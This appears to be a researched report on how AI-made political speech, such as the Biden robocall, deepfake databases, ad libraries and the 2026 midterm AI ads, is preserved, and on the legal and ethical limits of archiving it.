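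Two other cases concerned Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. In January 2024 a judge ruled that the company had not broken Meta's terms by collecting public data without logging in. In May, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, partly because federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying of posts its users owned. Skadden (2024), a law firm, notes that he might have decided differently if X had owned the posts or held an exclusive licence to them.

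After that ruling, Alsup let X revise some of its claims, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*, and in June 2025 the two companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. The ruling leaves open whether users could sue over the copying of their own posts. A researcher would probably rely on fair use, as American web archives do.

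The main US computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Act. The judges warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies" (quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz). But a lower court later found that hiQ, a data analytics firm, had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it.

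In August 2026 the same appeals court lifted an order that had kept an AI agent made by the company Perplexity off Amazon's website. The court reasoned that when customers tell the agent to do something on the site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If courts apply this reasoning to research, it could protect scientists who give volunteers a browser extension to record their own feeds. But the decision was preliminary and concerned computer misuse laws rather than terms of service.

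Researchers who copy public pages without logging in therefore face less legal risk than those who run test accounts, because opening an account usually means accepting the platform's terms. But they also see much less, since Instagram and X show little to people who have not logged in. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day, and have sent most disputes to courts in Texas, where the Californian rulings are not binding.

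The Trump administration gave foreign researchers in the United States another reason to be cautious by adopting a policy of denying or revoking visas, and of detaining and deporting people, for work such as platform research and fact-checking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked enforcement in July, after the Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued.

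### What the law may provide

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 40. A Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), would create one. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, and companies would have to provide data for approved projects. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), platforms would also have to publish real-time data about viral posts and descriptions of how they rank content. People who scraped public information would have legal protection if they followed privacy rules.

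PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* adds that only researchers at American universities and non-profits could apply, and that they could not obtain direct messages, biometric data or precise locations. PATA is a bill about social media, so it would probably not cover conversations with chatbots. Senators introduced it on 1 December 2025 and referred it to the Commerce Committee, the latest step listed in wtfvote.us' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors reintroduced it after earlier versions failed.

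Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations that would give researchers information from online services about online safety, but none appear to have been made. The relevant section, *Information for research about online safety matters*, has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but it gives researchers nothing until those regulations exist. On 30 March 2026 a minister said that the government had not yet published a consultation on them, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

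Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, a 2025 report by the British communications regulator, sets out three options for the government. It could clarify existing law, impose new duties on companies and have a regulator enforce them, or set up an independent intermediary to manage access. An intermediary would suit historians best, because it could keep a dataset after the first project to use it ended. Even then, historians could be limited to data related to "safety", which might include false voting information but not an ordinary change in how a platform ranked news.

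Canada's proposed Online Harms Act, introduced in February 2024, would have let a new regulator accredit researchers and order large social media services to give them data. The bill died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Meanwhile, TikTok's research API excluded Canadian accounts, even for researchers in other countries.

### Privacy, cost and competition

Platforms' strongest reason for restricting access is privacy, and their usual example is Cambridge Analytica. In the mid-2010s Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a quiz app to collect Facebook data about quiz takers and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the scandal contributed to a $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019. His case gives companies some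 reason to doubt that a university post guarantees data will be safe.

Kogan's app collected information that people had shared with friends, and many of those people never agreed to take part. That is a good reason to vet researchers and store data securely, but a much weaker reason to withhold a politician's public posts. Companies have also applied the privacy argument too broadly. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission replied that the settlement did not require it to disable the accounts.

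It is harder to decide whether to keep deleted posts. Bekavac and Mayer propose that research access should include every post a platform recommends to strangers, including posts that are later removed. This would preserve far more evidence of what voters saw, but also videos that teenagers regretted posting. An archive could reasonably keep deleted posts by candidates, governments and large news outlets. For everyone else, it could record only totals or hold the deleted posts in a sealed collection.

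Companies also have to pay for APIs, secure computers and staff to review applications. Musk has also accused Microsoft and OpenAI of taking X's data to train AI models, and Reddit restricted the Internet Archive because of AI companies. The data is valuable, but these firms are willing to sell it. According to The Hindu, Alsup wrote that X was happy to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid". Bekavac and Mayer add that commercial scrapers routinely collect richer data than platforms allow academics to see. Restricting approved researchers does little to stop those scrapers, and a contract could forbid researchers to use the data for training commercial models.

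Technology companies also fear open-ended legal duties. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on the industry-backed blog Disruptive Competition Project, calls the possible scope of the British power "very broad" and the introduction of the European rules "fraught". Vetted access in the EU has started slowly, which supports the second point, although the delays have so far hurt researchers more than companies.

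A common minimum standard could meet some of these objections. In November 2025 an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, proposed one for public posts that reach large audiences or come from influential accounts. Bekavac and Mayer would go further. They want platforms to supply all the details they already send to users' devices, and to set request limits high enough for approved projects to be possible. They would also let researchers scrape public posts from registered internet addresses or special accounts, so that platforms could tell them apart from commercial scrapers. Scraping is the most useful of these proposals for checking the data that platforms supply, because researchers cannot tell from that data alone what a company left out.

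### Countries with little bargaining power

TikTok opened its research API to Europeans in July 2023, shortly before the Digital Services Act began to apply to it. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues think the law was probably the reason. Countries with smaller markets and no such law have less influence over what companies offer. A Kenyan university that wants to study AI-made videos in a national election may have to find an American or European partner who can apply for access, and that partner's priorities will affect which questions get answered.

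Rules that look neutral can also exclude more material from small countries than from large ones. A threshold of 25,000 followers excludes few national politicians in the United States, but it could exclude most candidates and local newspapers in a country with two million people. Meta's lower threshold largely fixes this for future studies, but it does not restore posts that people deleted before November 2025, including those from the many national elections of 2024.

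Paid access has a similar effect, because a price that is high for an American university may exceed a whole department's research budget elsewhere. Local archivists can still save public pages, record their own feeds and ask volunteers for theirs. Some platforms also show how many views a video has had, but not who the viewers were or where they live. An archivist could record that a fake video had a million views, but not how many of them came from the country's own voters.

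## What remains of AI-made political speech?

AI-made political speech is most likely to survive if it ran as a paid advertisement, attracted journalists' attention or led to an investigation. The surviving records usually show who made it and what it cost, but not how many people noticed it or what they believed afterwards.

### The robocall that imitated Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary did not stop anyone from voting in November.

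The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) transcribes the message and details how Kramer arranged it, based largely on subpoenaed documents. At 8:57 a.m. on 20 January he emailed a script to an acquaintance, who used software from the company ElevenLabs to make two versions and sent them back by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. The next evening, a calling company played the message to voters on Kramer's list. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading a campaign for Biden.

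| Question | Surviving evidence |
|---|---|
| What did voters hear? | The audio file and a transcript |
| Who made the message, and how? | The script, emails, texts, payment records and a recorded interview with Kramer |
| Whom did Kramer want to reach? | His list of voters |
| How many calls went out? | The company's record of 9,581 calls |
| Who listened? | No full record, only reports from a few people who rang the displayed number |
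| What did they believe or do? | Almost nothing |

Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people, but the company's records from that night show that it started 9,581 calls. The records are better evidence than his memory, although the company may have called some people twice, and the total doesn't measure how many people listened.

The FCC did not have to find out whether anyone believed the message, because the law on false caller ID requires only an intent to deceive or cause harm. The best evidence that anyone did believe it comes from the former party chair, who received 11 calls from strangers by about 8 p.m. The chair called one back and reached a woman who said President Biden had called her.

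According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denied that the calls had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily. Biden could have won easily even if the calls kept some voters at home. American states record who voted, so a researcher with Kramer's list could compare turnout among the people on it with that of similar voters. But with about 9,600 people in each group and turnout near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.4 percentage points, so the comparison would probably miss the effect if the message had kept 100 people at home.

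The acquaintance has said he was asked to delete the emails that showed Kramer's involvement. If he had deleted them and kept quiet, investigators would have had a harder time finding out who ordered the calls. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges over the calls, so a historian would need the evidence from the trial as well as the FCC's file.

### How researchers collect political deepfakes

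Most political fakes never lead to a subpoena, and researchers studying them often start with databases such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which political scientists at Purdue University in Indiana began compiling in June 2023. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the collectors look for news reports about a fake, then follow links to social media posts and other articles. They include images and videos about prominent political figures, issues or events, going back to 2017. Some are "cheapfakes", made with ordinary editing rather than AI. The project initially left out audio-only recordings to keep the work manageable, so the Biden robocall would not have qualified.

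For each item, the collectors save a link, the file and any available counts of views, likes and shares. They record who made it, who shared it, whom it targeted, whether the person sharing it presented it as real, and whether it had a label or watermark. To check whether it is fake, they look for visual faults, such as extra fingers, and note the findings of outside fact-checkers. They also classify its purpose, such as satire or damaging someone's reputation, and record any harm that news outlets reported. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that judging purpose is partly subjective.

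The collectors now also import items from fact-checkers and other databases, according to *Fit for Purpose?* (2025). They include images and videos that people have called fake but that may be authentic. This is useful because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, but it means the number of entries is not the number of deepfakes.

The AI Incident Database covers far more than politics, and its editors group reports about the same case into one incident. A single entry under its *Information manipulation actors* covers at least 129 deepfakes that circulated before South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election. Each could have had its own entry in the Purdue database.

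| | Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry covers | One image or video | One incident, which may involve many items |
| Subject | Politics, mainly in English and in the United States | All kinds of AI harm |
| Sources | News, social media and other databases | Reports that people submit, mostly from the news |
| Checks | Visual faults and outside fact-checks | Editors' review of the reports |
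| Published count | Over 1,000 posts catalogued since the start of 2025, as of April 2026 | Over 500 incidents by 2023 |

The Purdue count comes from Schonauer (2026), who summarised a Guardian article in *In Focus*. The other figure, from Walker and colleagues, is now well out of date.

A third collection, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gathers AI incidents from the news. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study by the fact-checkers Agência Lupa and the college FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI-made political images and videos in Brazil between February and June 2026. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. Another AI-written entry, the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), covers several ads and includes the claim that they "are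 eroding voter trust". Establishing that would require evidence about voters, such as repeated surveys. These entries help readers find the original news reports but are a poor substitute for them.

### Why the counts cannot give a total

Databases contain only the fakes that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose 1,000 political deepfakes circulate in a year and a database has 100 of them. If it has 200 from the following year, the number in circulation may have doubled, or collectors may have found 200 out of another 1,000. Importing entries from another database could also produce the same rise.

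Researchers can sometimes estimate a total from the overlap between two lists:

total ≈ (items on list A × items on list B) / items on both lists

If one list has 200 fakes, another has 150 and 30 are on both, the estimated total is 1,000. The method assumes that the collectors worked independently and that every fake had an equal chance of getting onto each list. Political deepfake databases meet neither assumption. The Purdue team imports items from the AI Incident Database, and both databases depend on news coverage, which favours famous victims. If these problems raised the overlap from 30 to 90, the estimate would fall to 333, even though the number of fakes in circulation had not changed.

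### What ad libraries keep

Paid advertising is easier to count because the platform records every sale. An ad library is a searchable public database of ads that ran on a platform. Meta's library shows each political ad, who paid for it, ranges for the amount spent and the number of impressions, and the age, gender and region of the people who saw it. Impressions count every display of an ad, including repeat displays to the same person. Google's library also gives spending and impressions and lets users search by advertiser or region.

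The breakdown by age and region shows who received an ad, but not exactly whom the campaign wanted to reach or why the platform chose those viewers. Both companies require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content. An ad without a disclosure may have contained no such content, or the advertiser may have ignored the rule.

Meta keeps political ads public for seven years, and the first American ones reached that limit in 2025. *The disappearing ad library* (2025), by Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political advertising, gives dates for other places. British ads were due to start disappearing in late November 2025, EU ads in April 2026 and Brazilian ads in early 2027. An ad from the last days of the 2026 midterms should disappear around November 2033. Who Targets Me suspects that Meta will keep the files on its own servers and argues that leaving them public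 would cost almost nothing.

Google also keeps political ads for up to seven years, but other ads for only 365 days, according to PPC Land. An AI-made attack on a candidate that Google failed to recognise as political could therefore disappear six years early. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep all ads in a public database until a year after they last ran. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that on 4 November the European Commission began collecting evidence for guidelines on how these databases should work.

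### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The platforms' libraries do not cover television, so the best count of AI-made ads in the US midterms comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group in Connecticut that has long tracked political advertising. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports 33 such ads by May, 20 of which had first appeared since the start of April. The count reached 164 on 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a count of 220 by mid-October.

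For the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and looked for AI-made pictures in the ads they were already tracking. They call the result an undercount. A script written by a language model would leave no visible trace, and an undisclosed imitation of a voice could also go unnoticed. The rise from 33 to 220 does not measure how fast AI use grew, because campaigns always advertise more as an election approaches and growing news coverage probably made the ads easier to find.

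Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. This implies a 2024 figure of only about $60,000, which probably reflects how few AI-made ads researchers identified then more than what campaigns spent. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads, an imbalance too large to ignore, though the figure covers only the ads that researchers found.

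In May, 48% of the 33 ads had a disclaimer about AI. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. Neither figure measures compliance with the law, because there was no federal labelling rule and the states' rules differed. The Wesleyan researchers also found some ads by searching for disclaimers, which would over-represent labelled ads in their count. A proper test would take all the AI-made ads that ran in a state with a labelling law and check how many of those that needed a label had one. It could also check the AI disclosures in Meta's and Google's libraries, which nobody appears to have audited.

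What historians can learn about an individual video depends on who saved it. PolitiFact describes an ad from March in which the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading posts he had actually written on X. A historian would need copies of the ad and the original posts to judge how misleading the ad was.

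In the same race, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-made video on 21 January that portrayed a Republican rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the video had no AI disclosure, but a YouTube parody of Trump as a baby had the platform's notice about altered content. The newspaper added its own AI label to its screenshot of the parody and noted this in the caption. Anyone who later finds the screenshot without the caption could think the label was part of the video.

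OPB reported that Oregon officials investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a disclosure law with AI-made videos on social media. Such a case may preserve evidence about ordinary posts, which ad libraries do not cover.

Government accounts posted AI-made and altered material too. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester in Minnesota, altered to make her appear to be crying. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had already posted the original, so people could compare the two. In September 2025 Trump posted, and soon deleted, an AI-made video in the style of a Fox News report that promised Americans access to miraculous "medbeds". Journalists who had seen the post described it. The official copies should go to the National Archives, but the public generally cannot request such records until five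 years after a president leaves office.

For comparison with the previous election, researchers can use the AI Political Archive. CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024) describes this joint project of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, and a foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. The three organizations set out to document all uses of generative AI in the 2024 campaigns, not just deceptive ones, through their own research and submissions from others. The consultants' involvement could be especially valuable because campaign staff know about uses that leave no visible trace.

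### What happened to political ads in the EU

A new EU law on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Every political ad must now have a label that names the sponsor and any election it concerns, and shows whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. The ad must also include or link to a longer transparency notice, with details such as the cost. The publisher must keep the notice, with any changes, for seven years after the ad last runs, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025). (Who Targets Me gives the period as five years, which is wrong.)

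Google and Meta responded to the law by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) announced Google's decision almost a year in advance. Both companies argued that the law made political advertising too complicated to offer.

In its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)*, Google promised that past EU election ads would stay publicly accessible, "subject to retention policies". But on 28 September 2025 Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter on technology and politics, noticed that all 27 EU countries had disappeared from the political section of Google's ad library. According to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*, users could previously search ads back to 2018, with details of spending and targeting.

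Some of the old ads may have remained on individual advertisers' pages, which would be consistent with Google's promise. A researcher would then need to know the advertiser's name beforehand and might not find the spending figures. If Google now treats these ads as non-political, it may also have removed them under its 365-day limit by the autumn of 2026.

Meta did not remove its past EU ads in this way, although the oldest have begun to reach the seven-year limit. Researchers can still study spending before the German election of February 2025. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) estimates that parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before that vote, with the far-right AfD accounting for only 2.75%. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, official spending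 was effectively zero. A few hundred ads that mentioned the parties got past Meta's ban, but few came from official campaigns.

The law also provides for a public EU repository of online political ads. The Commission opened a pilot version on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers can use the pilot voluntarily, that their obligations will begin only when the final version opens, and that the Commission has not yet announced when that will be.

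The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists what the repository will store about each ad, including who paid, how much, where the money came from, and whether the advertiser used personal data for targeting. The repository will also record whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad, but the listed details do not include whether AI made it.

The repository may not keep the ads themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) requires each entry to include information that identifies the ad, but a permanent web address only "where available". The identifying information could be the ad's text, a transcript, a link to a video or just a number from the publisher. If the entry has only a link and the publisher takes the video down, later readers will know what the ad cost but not what it showed. A national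 library could prevent this by copying each linked file as soon as its entry appears. The rules do track corrections by requiring a publisher that changes an entry to submit a new numbered version.

Paid posts by influencers are another gap. Liberties, a European civil rights group, found in a study of Hungary that a party can pay an influencer to promote it without anyone having to enter the post in the repository. In January 2026, three months before the country's parliamentary election, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed that it had not named an authority to enforce the law. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes platforms' failures to enforce their own advertising rules during that election.

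### A deleted page in the Dutch election

The Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 was an early test of what record remains when political ads leave the largest platforms. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, examined 65 campaigns on a transparency portal run by the country's media industry. Only 43 named the media they had used. The centrist party D66 did not name the media for a campaign on which it spent €2.4 million. Most entries also left out the exact texts, images or videos.

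Some of the most popular AI-made material appeared in ordinary posts rather than advertising. AlgoSoc tracked a Facebook page that posted AI-made racist images and attacks on politicians. The magazine De Groene Amsterdammer found that two far-right members of parliament ran it. The page had more total engagement, such as likes and comments, than any other Dutch political page on Facebook, until its owners deleted it after the scandal.

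No ad library would have covered these posts, because nobody had paid Facebook to show them. The surviving record consists of the magazine's investigation, AlgoSoc's measurements and any copies people made in time. If researchers had collected the images through the Meta Content Library, Meta's rules would have required them to erase their copies after the owners deleted the page. The engagement figures show that the page was popular, but not whether its followers knew that politicians ran it or whether it changed how they voted.

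### Private messages, live audio and undisclosed text

Only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt WhatsApp messages, so neither a crawler nor WhatsApp itself can supply an archive with the text. Researchers can join large groups that admit strangers, ask volunteers to donate messages, or work with fact-checkers who invite the public to forward suspicious ones. Each method biases the collection differently. Open groups attract committed supporters, volunteers may leave out messages from friends, and people send fact-checkers what they already doubt. A forwarded video rarely shows who made it or how many people received it.

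Somebody has to record short-lived video while it is public. An archive that visits candidates' accounts once a week would miss most of their Instagram Stories. Some posts may be visible only to a campaign's followers, so an archive would also need volunteers who follow the candidates and record their own screens.

Live audio leaves even less of a record. A campaign could phone voters with an imitation voice and have a model generate each reply, so that no two voters would hear the same words. The Biden robocall was much easier to preserve because every call played the same file. Audio from a live system would have to come from the operator or from voters who recorded their calls, and some American states prohibit recording a call without the other party's consent.

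Text that AI helped to write may be public without any record of how the author used AI. Even a reliable detector could not show what a speechwriter asked for or changed. Researchers can at least collect campaign emails and text messages by signing up to receive them, as Princeton researchers did with emails in the 2020 campaign.

AI makes that method less complete, because a campaign can cheaply send different versions of a message to different people. If a campaign sent each supporter one of 100 versions, chosen at random, an archive with 20 addresses would collect about 18 versions on average. With 100 addresses it would collect about 63, and with 300 about 95. If the campaign instead chose each version according to the supporter's age or interests, extra addresses with the same profile would not help. Archivists would have to recruit real supporters of different kinds, or persuade the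 campaign to deposit its own files after the election.

### Who should keep harmful fakes?

If an archive deletes a fake after fact-checkers expose it, the fact-checkers' work becomes harder to verify. Later researchers may want to trace how people edited the file or check whether a politician was right to call it fake. Keeping the file also lets them retest it with a better detector, which is useful because the Brazilian study found that detection tools often failed to identify AI-made political material.

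A fake can still do harm after an archive acquires it. Someone could download an imitation of a candidate's voice and use it in the next election, or cut the archive's explanation from a fake video and post the video as new. Each new viewer of a sexual deepfake adds to the harm done to the person it depicts. A public link to the original post can also send more people to it, and the link preserves nothing if the post disappears.

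Visible warnings help, but putting one across a video changes the evidence, as with The Texas Tribune's screenshot. An archive should therefore restrict access to an unaltered master file and show the public a labelled copy. The public catalogue could give the date, the source, a description and the reasons for considering the item fake. It could also publish the master file's checksum, so that anyone with an exact copy could confirm the match without access to the master. A platform's compressed version would have a different checksum, so the archive would need to list one for each version it had collected.

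Different fakes need different restrictions. The FCC published the words of the Biden message but removed the telephone number voters were told to call, which protects the household whose number Kramer used. An obvious parody of a president could be open to everyone. A realistic recording with false voting instructions might be limited to vetted researchers until the election is over, while the public reads a transcript with a correction. For sexual deepfakes, a written description would usually be enough for the public, and the archive should keep the file only if it is legal and there is a strong reason, such as a court case.

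An archive could use restricted access to hide material that embarrasses a government or a donor. Politicians should therefore be able to request restrictions on a fake that harms them but not to veto its preservation, and the archive should publish its reasons whenever it closes a file. A university database on a commercial platform, like Purdue's on Airtable, is a convenient place to start a collection. A national library would be a better home for files that may have to stay closed for decades, because its funding and legal duties do not depend on one research team.
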